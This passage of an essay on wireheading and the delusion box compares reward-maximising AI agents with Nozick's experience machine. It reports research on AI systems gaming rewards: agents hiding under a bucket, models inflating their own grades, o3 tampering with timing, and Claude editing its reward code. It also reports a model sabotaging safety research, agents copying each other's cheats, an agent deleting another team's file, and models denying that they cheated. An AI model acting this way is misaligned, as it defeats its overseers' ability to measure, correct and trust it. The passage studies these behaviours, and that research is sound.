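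This depends on what the robot's model has to predict. If no future observation could reveal whether a diamond was real, training the model to predict observations would not push it to represent the difference. The reward function also has to interpret the robot's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the robot may be able to get reward by entering a belief state that the function wrongly counts as success.

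Learning can cause such a misreading without any tampering. Suppose a robot's model represents 90% confidence that a door is open and 10% that it is shut as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might list the two possibilities in the opposite order, so that the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old order and meant to reward opening the door would then reward shutting it.

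An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to preserve its old model, or to make sure the reward function changed to match any new one. If the agent instead planned as if its model would never change, it would have no reason to protect or corrupt the model, but its designers would have to translate the goal each time the model changed. Hibbard expects the agent to match its specifications again as it learns, but he leaves the method to other research.

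The agent's model may also be wrong. In his 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler and more serious problems. He gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. His reply holds for mistakes that show up in ordinary life, but a model can predict everything the agent has ever seen and still be wrong about what the agent's goal refers to.

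Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an operator in Oxford who evaluates an agent and types its reward at a keyboard. The agent could model its reward as whatever number somebody types or as how satisfied the operators are. Both models predict the same rewards as long as the operators type honestly, so the agent can't learn from normal experience which is right. An ordinary reward-driven agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out.

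Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic. It considers its models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models. Suppose it gives the keyboard model a probability of 60% and the satisfaction model 38%. Honest work earns a reward of 0.8 under both models, while taking over the keyboard earns 1 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model. With a threshold of 95%, the agent considers both models and works honestly, because the worst-case reward is 0.8 for honest work and 0 for taking over the keyboard. With a threshold of 50%, it would consider only the keyboard model and take over the keyboard.

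The agent therefore behaves well without knowing what its reward refers to, as long as it gives enough weight to the correct possibility. Pessimism also discourages it from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, possibly a human, who chooses its action whenever it asks. They prove that it asks less and less often, and that it eventually does at least about as well as the mentor. They accept that the full calculation is intractable, so a real machine would need an approximation, for which these guarantees might not hold.

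## Experiments on trained AI systems

Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser uses the delusion box because they defined the agent to value only reward. Developers of a trained system choose what to reward, but they don't define what the system values, so they have to find out by experiment what it does when it can get the reward without doing the task.

Suppose a chess program earns points for winning and for each piece it captures. It might exploit a loophole in this scoring rule by putting off checkmate to capture more pieces. If it can write to the file that holds its score, it might enter a higher score. If it controls its own camera, it might alter its percepts by showing itself a picture of a won game.

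Delaying checkmate differs from using the delusion box because the program's score is accurate and its designers can solve the problem by no longer rewarding the program for pieces. Changing the rule wouldn't solve the other two problems. Africa and Ting (2026) make the same distinction in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, using "wireheading" only for interference with the measurement. Many researchers count all three as reward hacking or cheating, so it is often unclear how much of a published cheating rate is relevant to the delusion box.

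### The tomato garden

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind, including Orseau, turned the delusion box into a small computer game in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017). The game is set in a garden divided into squares, some of which contain tomato plants. The agent moves one square at a time and waters a plant by walking onto it. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out, so a plant left alone for 20 steps has about a 54% chance of still being watered. The agent's reward at each step depends on how many plants look watered.

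In a gridworld built by Leike and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for the plants it sees as watered. If it steps onto a square that holds a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered, though the plants themselves haven't changed. It gets the maximum reward for as long as it stays there, while an agent that actually waters the plants usually has a few drying out. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that really are watered.

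"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) tested two reinforcement-learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, in a simulated garden where they were rewarded for tomatoes that looked watered. Using a bucket made every tomato look watered, even the dry ones. Each program was trained for a million steps, 20 times with different random seeds, and the worst quarter of the runs was discarded. Both programs learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes, so they earned high rewards but scored poorly on a hidden measure of how many tomatoes were actually watered.

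Each of these programs was a small neural network that began with no knowledge of the game and came to repeat whatever had brought reward, so their behavior doesn't show that they preferred an illusion to a real garden. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the square isn't a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant. If it had been a sprinkler, the programs could have received the same observations and rewards, and staying on the square would have been right.

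An agent can also be drawn to something useless because it is mistaken. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, describe a simulated agent that has to meet three needs but knows its own body only through limited signals. They predict from its design that if a substance produces the signals that used to mean a need was being met, the agent will keep going back to it, as zebrafish go back to a place where they have received drugs, until the unmet need becomes too strong to miss. They have not observed this behaviour. The agent would have to be fooled into it, unlike a reward maximiser with a delusion box. Solms and colleagues think such an agent might plausibly feel something, but accept that the behaviour alone wouldn't prove it.

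Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the tomato garden to four language models as a grid of text characters. Their prompt listed the possible moves but didn't describe the goal or how the game calculated reward. These are the average scores over 100 games of up to 50 steps:

| Model | Reward received | Hidden score for real watering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
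| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The gap between the columns suggests that three of the models spent time under the bucket, but none of them simply stayed there. Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum reward at about 55, based on the original game, which lasted 100 steps. Even if the maximum in the shorter game is half that, GPT-5-mini received only about half of it. A model that had no description of the reward might also have wandered onto the square without any interest in its effect.

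Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on a boat race with a loophole in its scoring rule, but didn't train any on the tomato garden. The boat earns points each time it crosses an arrow in the right direction, so it can score by moving back and forth over a single arrow. Before training, the models did badly on both reward and the hidden score, which measures progress around the track. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) moved back and forth, earning a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

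The loophole gave the models little advantage. Leike and colleagues say that it earns the same reward as sailing around the track, and a larger model that completed whole laps in Çağatan and Zhao's tests received a reward of about 24. The trained models found the loophole first, training strengthened their use of it, and they never tried completing laps. This fits Turner's description of reward as something that strengthens whatever led to it, better than the idea that training produces a system that looks for the most reward.

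### Models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly use language models to assess their own work during training. Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model's assessment of its work becomes its reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a measure of how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each model did each task under three conditions:

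- **Control:** The model did the task, and its reward was an outside score for accuracy.
- **Honest:** The model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but its reward was still the outside score.
- **Self-grade:** The model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Training made the model's answer and grade more likely in future if the round's reward was above the recent average, and less likely if it was below. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade counted.

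When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade was ignored, so making the grade the reward added about 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the grade was ignored, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

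Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because cheating is more attractive when a model is unsure of doing well. A simpler explanation is that once a model always gives itself a grade close to 1, its inflation is about 1 minus its outside score, so it will be large on any task the model does badly. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20.

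The models may also have been less overconfident than the figure of 0.55 suggests. A good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference. If a model fairly gives such a summary 0.75 and the overlap score is 0.20, the model is counted as inflating its grade by 0.55.

Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this to suggest that capable models may treat honest work and cheating as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in the self-grade condition. It seems more likely that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and that nothing in the training made it stop.

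The self-grade condition closely resembles a delusion box that acts only on the reward. Africa and Ting prove that a reward maximiser in this position would always give itself the top grade. If honest work earns at most 0.2, for example, each honest grade gives it at least 0.8 less reward than the top grade. Llama and Mistral could learn to give high grades without working this out or even representing the grade as their reward, because whenever they happened to give a high grade, training made high grades more likely. They also didn't tamper with anything, because the experimenters had given them control of the grade.

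### Models that alter their tests

More capable models sometimes interfere with a measurement that nobody has put under their control. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes interfered with the timing when it was supposed to make a program run faster. How often it cheated depended on the task, from about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks to less than 1% on a broader set.

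In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether a model that learns milder forms of cheating will go on to tamper with its own reward. They trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with flattery and progressing to altering a checklist of its own work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the program that calculated its reward, and it did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The cheating it had learned therefore sometimes extended to tampering with reward, but a system whose main goal was reward should have edited the program far more often.

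In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where these methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of trials.

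This spread to other behaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions permitted cheating. The model still learned to cheat, but it no longer learned to sabotage research. A plausible explanation is that cheating strengthened a general tendency to act against the developers only when it went against their wishes. If the effect of training depended only on which actions earned reward, the instructions should have made little difference.

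Cheating can also spread between AI agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too.

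Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, and only 2% of the others did.

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. An agent that cheated only to get its work accepted should have avoided a method that had just failed. Many of these agents were probably imitating their teammates, or taking the record as a guide to how people did the task. The label had some effect, though, because nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted.

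### Cheating rates in 2026

Current AI models differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

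Gray Swan counts several different things as cheating. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent did free up the space, and it didn't alter its score or percepts. Its behaviour was bad for the other team but has little in common with using a delusion box.

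Cybersecurity tests have also found high rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks with three different prompts and had each of the 1,518 runs checked. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor searches the records for cheating but may miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as minimum estimates. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. The US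 standards agency NIST also counts cases in which an agent solves a task with information that the task's designers didn't mean it to have. A model that finds the answer to a puzzle online may have broken the rules of the test, but people usually want a research assistant to look up answers.

None of these rates shows that a system cares about reward. After training, a model can cheat on a test even when passing brings it no reward. It may be trying to finish the task as it understands it, or repeating a method that worked in training. It may also have copied what others did, as many of Vaid's agents seem to have done.

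Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that a model that cheats when little is at stake will also cheat when the stakes are higher. MacDiarmid and colleagues' sabotage result supports this concern. The concern is about whether people can trust the model, and it would remain even if no model ever tried to increase its own reward.

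### Do trained systems seek reward?

Besides his point about what reward does during training, Turner gives two reasons to doubt that a trained system will seek reward. First, mathematical proofs that a learner will end up with the most rewarding behaviour assume that it explores thoroughly. Second, reward can only strengthen behaviour that has been tried. Someone who never tries cocaine doesn't form a habit of taking it, however rewarding it would be.

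His other reason is that a system with its own goals can foresee how seeking reward would change them. A robot that wants rubbish in the bin can predict that pressing its reward button would make it more likely to press the button again and less likely to collect rubbish. It therefore has a reason not to press it, much like Hibbard's reason for avoiding methamphetamine.

This protects only a system that already has other goals and understands the button. If the robot bumps into the button on its first day, training will reinforce pressing it. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what it does. A2C and Rainbow had the bucket within reach from the start and understood nothing about it, so the tomato experiment is not evidence against his argument.

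Critics think today's language models do pursue reward, and reply that Turner's argument better fits older, simpler learners. If developers take a language model already trained on text about rewards and graders and train it further on thousands of different tasks, a habit of writing neat code will help with some of the tasks, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards will help with nearly all of them. Training could therefore strengthen reasoning about the score more than any skill that helps with only one task.

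Turner partly accepts this. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because a model that already has the concept of reward may produce thoughts about it, which training could then strengthen. The model may also have learned from its training text that clever AIs seek reward, and come to act that way. But he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably puts reward before its task. He also points out that a habit of doing tasks well would help with every task, just as thinking about the score would, so varied training doesn't particularly favour thinking about the score.

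Part of the disagreement comes from treating learning and acting as one process. The essay *two notions of a goal* points out that the two are separate in a system that stops learning when its developers release it, whereas people learn and act at the same time. Critics can be right that a training method pushes a system towards more reward, and Turner can also be right that the trained system doesn't choose its actions for the sake of reward. Neither point settles what a particular system is trying to do. Turner agrees that some systems, such as AIXI, seek reward by design.

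Several observations could help to settle the question for a particular system:

| Test | A system that seeks reward | A system with other goals or habits | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can edit its own reward | Usually does so | Rarely does so | Denison and colleagues' model rarely did |
| It learns that a method no longer earns reward | Stops using it at once | May continue until further training | Mixed results from Vaid and Kouremetis |
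| It learns that the grader rewards wrong answers, but the user wants right ones | Gives wrong answers | Gives right answers if it aims to help the user | None from these experiments |
| It is sure that nobody is scoring it | Has no reason to cheat for reward | May still cheat | Hard to arrange |

Kouremetis's study illustrates why the results are hard to interpret. He told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. A system that pursues a high score would have a reason to stop, but so would one that simply follows instructions. Eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt, perhaps out of habit or because they expected not to be caught. Four models cheated more after a warning, which would be unexpected from either kind of system.

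An experiment would be more informative if the grader rewarded something other than what the user asked for, because a model that followed instructions would then answer differently from one that sought reward. For example, experimenters could take the models that Africa and Ting trained to give high grades, tell them that low grades now earn more reward, and ask them to grade their work accurately. A model that sought reward and believed this would immediately give low grades even to its best work. A model with a habit of giving high grades would keep giving them until further training weakened the habit. A model that followed the instruction would give its good work high grades and its bad work low ones.

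It is harder to test how a system behaves when it believes nobody is scoring it. Africa and Ting note that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being evaluated. A model that suspects a hidden grader may behave as if there were one, whatever the experimenters tell it.

Researchers also can't tell what a model wants just by reading its written reasoning. A model that writes that it should do something "to get a higher reward" may want reward for its own sake, but it may also be using the phrase to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or planning to use the reward for something else. Any of these can lead it to write the same sentence and take the same action.

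The most direct evidence for Turner's view is that the model in Denison and colleagues' experiment rarely tampered with its reward, though it could have increased it that way without doing the task. But that model dates from 2024, and a system might also leave its reward alone because it hasn't realised that it can change it, or because it expects someone to notice. Repeating the experiment with current models that clearly understand they can change their reward would be a stronger test.

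## What carries over from people to reward-driven agents

Experiments rarely show what goal a trained system has, so some writers borrow answers from the older debate about people. In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter imagine a machine that offers very pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world. They write that a reward maximiser would enter it and a utility agent would not. Roff calls reward hacking in general "old wine in a new bottle". She argues that an agent that learns from reward reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges each act by how much pleasure it produces. Utilitarians of this kind have always had to accept the experience machine, so in her view the delusion box is nothing new.

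### Who would go in

Everitt and Hutter are right about the reward maximiser only if the machine gives it reward. Nozick's machine supplies pleasant experiences, which are no use in themselves to a reward maximiser. Suppose a program receives a reward of 0.6 per step for playing chess honestly. It will stay out of a machine that offers the appearance of a world championship but a reward of only 0.2 per step, and it would enter one that showed it a blank wall and gave a reward of 1.

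Their claim about the utility agent assumes that the machine stops its user from affecting the world outside. An agent whose only goal is a finished hospital refuses Nozick's experience machine because it couldn't work on the hospital from inside. But Nozick also imagined a result machine, which produces in the world whatever its user would have produced. With that machine, the hospital would be built either way, so the agent would be indifferent between working and entering the experience machine, and would enter if that added one bed to the hospital. Many of Nozick's readers would still hesitate, because they want the world to go well but also want to do things themselves and be in touch with it. A designer could add those wishes to a utility function, but an agent can maximize utility without them. The closest human equivalent of the hospital agent is a parent who would enter the machine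 for life to pay for a child's operation.

Roff's comparison works best for the source of pleasure or reward. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held that push-pin, a children's game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Similarly, a robot that earns as much reward by turning in circles as by exploring has no reason to prefer exploring.

A utilitarian counts everybody's pleasure. Suppose a doctor would get 100 units of pleasure in the machine. Outside, she would get only 20, but her work would give her patients 300. A utilitarian doctor stays out, because 320 is more than 100. A reward maximiser that receives 100 with the box and 20 without it uses the box, whatever happens to the patients. Roff acknowledges that utilitarianism is not egoism, and that a reward-driven agent lacks the social feeling and moral education on which utilitarians rely. The closer human counterpart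 is therefore an egoist who seeks only her own pleasure. Nozick hides this difference by letting everyone plug in, which removes the doctor's reason to stay outside, whereas a delusion box serves only the agent that controls it.

### Good for the agent, or good for its designers

Both comparisons fail to separate what is good for an agent, what it would choose, and what its designers want. Nozick asks what is good for a person. Ring and Orseau ask which agents would use the box and whether their designers would want that, but not whether the box is good for the agent. An agent that uses it has found a shortcut its designers don't want, although from the agent's own perspective "it is just doing its job".

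A critic of hedonism can argue that a person who refuses the machine has noticed something valuable. We learn nothing about value from a utility agent's refusal, because it follows from a formula that somebody gave the agent. The same is true of a reward maximiser's acceptance, so even a thousand reward maximisers accepting the box would not be evidence that pleasure is the only good.

Roff holds that using the box becomes impermissible only if we assume some further truth about what makes a life worth living. But designers can object without any view about the good life. Roff recognises this when she says that a reward hack looks bad only by an outside standard, such as what the designer wanted. A hospital that bought a program to schedule operations can complain if the program fakes the schedule. Even a convinced hedonist would complain, because patients in pain would be waiting for surgery.

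One piece of reasoning does carry over. On a mental state theory, two lives that feel the same are equally good, so Molly's life is no better for her than Polly's is for Polly. For a reward maximiser, two histories that bring the same rewards are equally good, so a real win is no better than a fake one. In both cases, a device that produces the same experiences or rewards without the real events is just as good, and it is better if it takes fewer resources or is more reliable.

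The two debates then diverge. If Polly's life seems worse, we have some reason to think that a theory of well-being is false, but we can't answer Nozick by changing what is good for people. If a program fakes its wins, its designers have told it to maximise the wrong thing, and they can try giving it a different goal.

### What each user gives up

Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser's use of the delusion box with human drug use, but add that the agent, unlike a person on drugs, can still reason and receive information from the world. They think the goal seeker and the prediction seeker are more like humans, because they have to blind themselves.

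| | Nozick's user | Reward maximiser with a box | Goal seeker with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device replaces | Every experience | Only the reward, if the agent prefers | The readings that count towards its goal |
| Does the user know about it afterwards? | No | Yes, because its history includes its instructions to the box | Yes, for the same reason |
| Can the user still act on the world? | No | Yes | Yes, but it may not see the results |
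| Can the user stop? | Not until the programmed period ends | At any step | At any step |

Nozick's user has to forget being in the machine, because few people could go on enjoying the experience of writing a great novel if they remembered that they hadn't written one. A reward maximiser using a delusion box gets the same reward even if it knows where the reward comes from, so it gains nothing by deceiving itself. It may even value accurate beliefs highly, since they help it keep the box running.

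The goal seeker can no longer see the board, but it isn't fooled either. It knows that it wrote the referee's messages itself, but its goal requires only that the messages arrive. A person like this would consider herself married after watching a film of a wedding that she knew had never happened. So Ring and Orseau are right that the goal seeker is closer to the human case in what it can see, but not in what it believes.

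Someone floating in Nozick's tank can't hurt anyone outside. A reward maximiser with a delusion box can still see and act, and it has a reason to stop anyone who might switch off the box, so thinking of the agent as a contented addict makes it seem safer than it is.

### Would either agent leave?

In the reversed experience machine, you learn that you are already inside and have to decide whether to leave. The value functions that Everitt and Hutter define determine whether each agent would leave. Suppose an agent's actual state inside the machine is worth 2, but its sensor turns this into a 10. Outside, its life would be worth 6 and the sensor would be accurate, so the agent would receive 6.

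| | Value of staying in | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 10 | 6 | Stays |
| Utility agent | 2 | 6 | Leaves |

If the agents start outside, the numbers are the same, so the reward maximiser enters and the utility agent stays out. Neither formula has a term for where the agent starts, so neither agent has a status quo bias. People are less consistent, since far more of them refuse to enter Nozick's machine than choose to leave De Brigard's.

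A designer could create the bias by adding a bonus of 5 to whatever the agent already has. Outside the machine, a reward maximiser would then value staying out at 6 + 5 = 11 and entering at 10, so it would refuse to enter. Inside, it would value staying at 10 + 5 = 15 and leaving at 6, so it would stay. An observer who saw only the refusal might wrongly conclude that the agent cared about the real world.

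Doubt can produce a similar pattern without any bias. Perhaps the utility agent isn't sure that the stranger who tells it about the machine is honest. If he is lying, its present life is real and worth 10, and following him would leave it with nothing. With p as the probability that he is telling the truth, the options are worth:

Stay: 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p

Leave: 6p

Leaving is better only if p is above 10/14, or about 71%. Below that, even an agent that cares only about the real world stays. Some of De Brigard's students may have chosen to stay for this reason, since a stranger at the door may not be reliable.

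Learning can produce the pattern too, and this matters more for trained systems. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses agents that judge plans by a learned value function, which estimates how good each plan is. Reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has acted. An agent that has never short-circuited its reward judges the idea by its old estimate, which may be low. If it short-circuits its reward once, the estimate rises and it will favor doing so again. Whether an agent of this design short-circuits its reward can therefore depend on whether it has done so before.

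An agent's preference for staying in the delusion box can look like status quo bias when its values have actually changed. Reversing the choice can't distinguish bias from changed values if the agent has already received reward from the box. Before the agent had ever used the box, researchers would have to ask whether it would enter and whether it would leave if it were already inside. De Brigard's students met this condition because they only imagined having lived in the machine. Someone who had really spent forty years there might have learned to care about different things.

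### Reward and happiness

Calling a reward maximiser hedonistic suggests that it would enjoy the box. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat reward as the counterpart of pleasure but distinguish both from happiness. They leave aside whether an agent consciously feels anything. On their definition, an agent's happiness at each step is:

r + γV(h′) − V(h)

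Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(h) is the future reward it expected before this step, and V(h′) is the future reward it expects afterwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Happiness is therefore how much better things have turned out than the agent expected.

If γ is 0.9 and a delusion box pays 1 at every step, an agent that knows this expects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. Its happiness at each step is then:

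1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0

The agent is happy only when it discovers the box. If it used to expect a reward of 0.5 per step, V(h) was 5, so its happiness at discovery is 1 + 9 − 5 = 5. After that, its happiness is 0 for as long as it keeps the box, even though it receives the highest possible reward. If it later loses the box for good and goes back to 0.5 per step, its happiness at that moment is 0.5 + 4.5 − 10 = −5.

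Playing chess honestly brings the same average happiness as the box. Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that knows its environment has an expected happiness of zero. Suppose a program plays a single game and knows that it has a 70% chance of winning. A win is worth 1 and brings a happiness of 0.3. A loss is worth 0 and brings −0.7. The average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The honest program's happiness still depends on the result, while the agent in the box stays at zero because nothing there surprises it.

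The reward maximiser would still use the box, because it adds up reward, not happiness. Daswani and Leike point out that an agent that explicitly tried to maximise its own happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner. Such an agent could succeed by permanently expecting no future reward, since the box would then bring it a happiness of 1 at every step. But an agent that expects nothing from any action has no basis for choosing between actions.

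Forgetting would also help. If something kept the agent's expectations at 5, its happiness in the box would be 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5 at every step. Unlike an agent in a plain delusion box, Nozick's user forgets having plugged in and can ask for surprises. On this definition, both could help keep the user happy.

Daswani and Leike also explain why the size of a reward can't measure happiness. Giving a chess program a reward of 101 for a win and 100 for anything else, instead of 1 and 0, gives it no reason to play differently, as long as it can't affect how many rewards it receives. If reward were happiness, the change would make the program much happier without changing how it plays. The same objection seems to apply to their own comparison of reward with pleasure. We can infer from the delusion box's reward of 1 which outcomes the agent prefers, but not that the agent is enjoying itself.

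Evidence from people doesn't settle whether Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness is right. They used data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles, and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. Predictions from the definition had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for predictions from accumulated reward alone. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the average reward in the game was close to zero, so the two measures gave similar predictions. The definition fits studies in which lottery winners and accident victims mostly returned to their usual level of happiness, but it doesn't explain why that level differs between people.

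Biology gives another reason for caution. Daswani and Leike note that dopamine is closely connected to what they call happiness, yet rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still lick their lips at sugar. A signal that an animal uses to learn what to do next may be neither pleasure nor happiness, even in a brain capable of both.

### People as an existence proof

Some people take a more hopeful lesson from the human case. From infancy, pain, hunger and other people's approval shape what we want, yet many of us would refuse the machine, and most people never try heroin. If creatures that learn from reward can come to care about the world, a reward-trained AI might too. Turner makes a similar point about what reward does in training, but people would be an actual example of reward learners that care about the world.

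Byrnes thinks the human brain works by a form of reinforcement learning, with inborn drives as its source of reward. On this view, people who have never tried addictive drugs avoid them because their learned value function assigns a low value to the idea of taking them.

He expects artificial agents of this type to want noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before a reward. If pressing a red button brings reward, the agent will probably want someone to press it, and may try to take control of the button. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it knows exactly how buttons work. It might judge that doing so would destroy something good and stop it from caring about the button.

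In the discussion below the essay, a reader asks about a drug that would make a mathematician feel they had solved the Riemann hypothesis, which was still an open problem. The reader expects the mathematician to refuse. Byrnes thinks the answer depends on what the pill offers:

- If it promises the experience of working out something important and being admired for it, the mathematician may assume that they will solve some other problem, and accept.
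- If it gives a false memory of the proof, they will refuse.
- If it gives only the good feeling, they will think of cocaine and refuse.

He adds that some mathematicians would let someone secretly tell them the proof so that they could take the credit. These are guesses about imaginary mathematicians, but they suggest that there is more than one kind of contact with reality, because the proof and the admiration would be real but the achievement would not.

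To count as an existence proof, the human example has to support three claims:

1. Some people care about the world for its own sake.
2. They came to do so by learning from reward.
3. The same kind of learning could work in a machine.

The first claim has the best support, since substantial minorities of survey participants choose reality even when it means giving up a lot of pleasure. The choice was hypothetical, but showing that some people value more than their experiences requires only a few who mean their answer, even if others would happily plug in.

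There is much less evidence for the second claim. The reader who asked about the pill suspects that evolution is mostly responsible for our attachment to reality, because people survive in dangerous places even though nobody can learn from a fatal mistake. Byrnes replies that evolution acts partly through reward. For example, an inborn fear of heights makes cliff edges unpleasant, and people then learn flexible ways of avoiding them. Either account could explain why someone refuses the machine. If evolution gave us our attachment to reality more directly, our existence shows that such a creature is possible, but not that a designer could produce one by rewarding it in training.

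The reader also doubts that designers could make an agent care about the right link in the chain that leads to reward. A very simple agent might enjoy watching videos of someone pressing the button. A cleverer one would want a real press, and an even cleverer one might want to short the wire. Byrnes answers that an agent that keeps learning will soon notice that no reward follows the video. But shorting the wire does produce reward, so in that case his argument depends on the agent never trying it.

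Byrnes thinks the third claim is probably true, partly because some people, including some very clever and ambitious ones, seem to have good values. But he says nobody yet has a workable plan for building such a machine. He thinks that something in the human reward system makes kindness and fitting in seem good in themselves, that nobody understands how it works, and that agents without it will be callous. An agent that wants the red button pressed cares about the world, but it might injure its owner to reach the button. The human example is therefore a good reply to anyone who says that reward-trained systems must care only about reward, but it doesn't guarantee that they will care about people.

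Silverstein would support the second claim, since on his account people learn to value contact with reality because deception usually hurts them. His account also suggests that agents should fail to learn this when deception brings reward instead. In the tomato garden, standing under the bucket always brought reward, and A2C and Rainbow learned to stand there.

Such desires can also fade. Silverstein says he would eventually lose his desire to study philosophy if it kept making him unhappy. Similarly, an agent that kept learning with access to a delusion box might lose its interest in real chess if fake wins brought more reward than real ones for long enough. On his account, designers would have to penalize illusions during training, then either keep delusion boxes out of reach or stop the agent from learning before it found one.

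Silverstein argues that people refuse the experience machine because of a desire that is useful in ordinary life but would no longer serve them inside the machine. Designers would want a chess program to behave the same way, pursuing real wins even when fake ones would earn more reward.

Byrnes points out that people who avoid drugs are overruling their own reward function, and that some go further and change it. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, for example, which makes drinking unpleasant. We admire this in people because we are on their side, but a programmer who was relying on reward to control an agent would have reason to worry if the agent did the same.

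Another participant in the discussion finds it plausible that people will want to plug in once they have thought about it long enough. This participant would not plug in yet, because they are unsure what is really valuable and because they might have a better and longer life in the machine if they wait until they have more resources. Both reasons could disappear, and people would then be an example of creatures that had only postponed entering the delusion box.

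Language models complicate the argument because they can acquire human attitudes without learning them from reward. Byrnes notes that a model trained to predict text takes much of its behaviour from the people who wrote the text. Such a model might say it would refuse the experience machine only because most people who write about it refuse. Its answer would not show that reward can teach a system to care about the world.

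### Would the box be bad for an AI?

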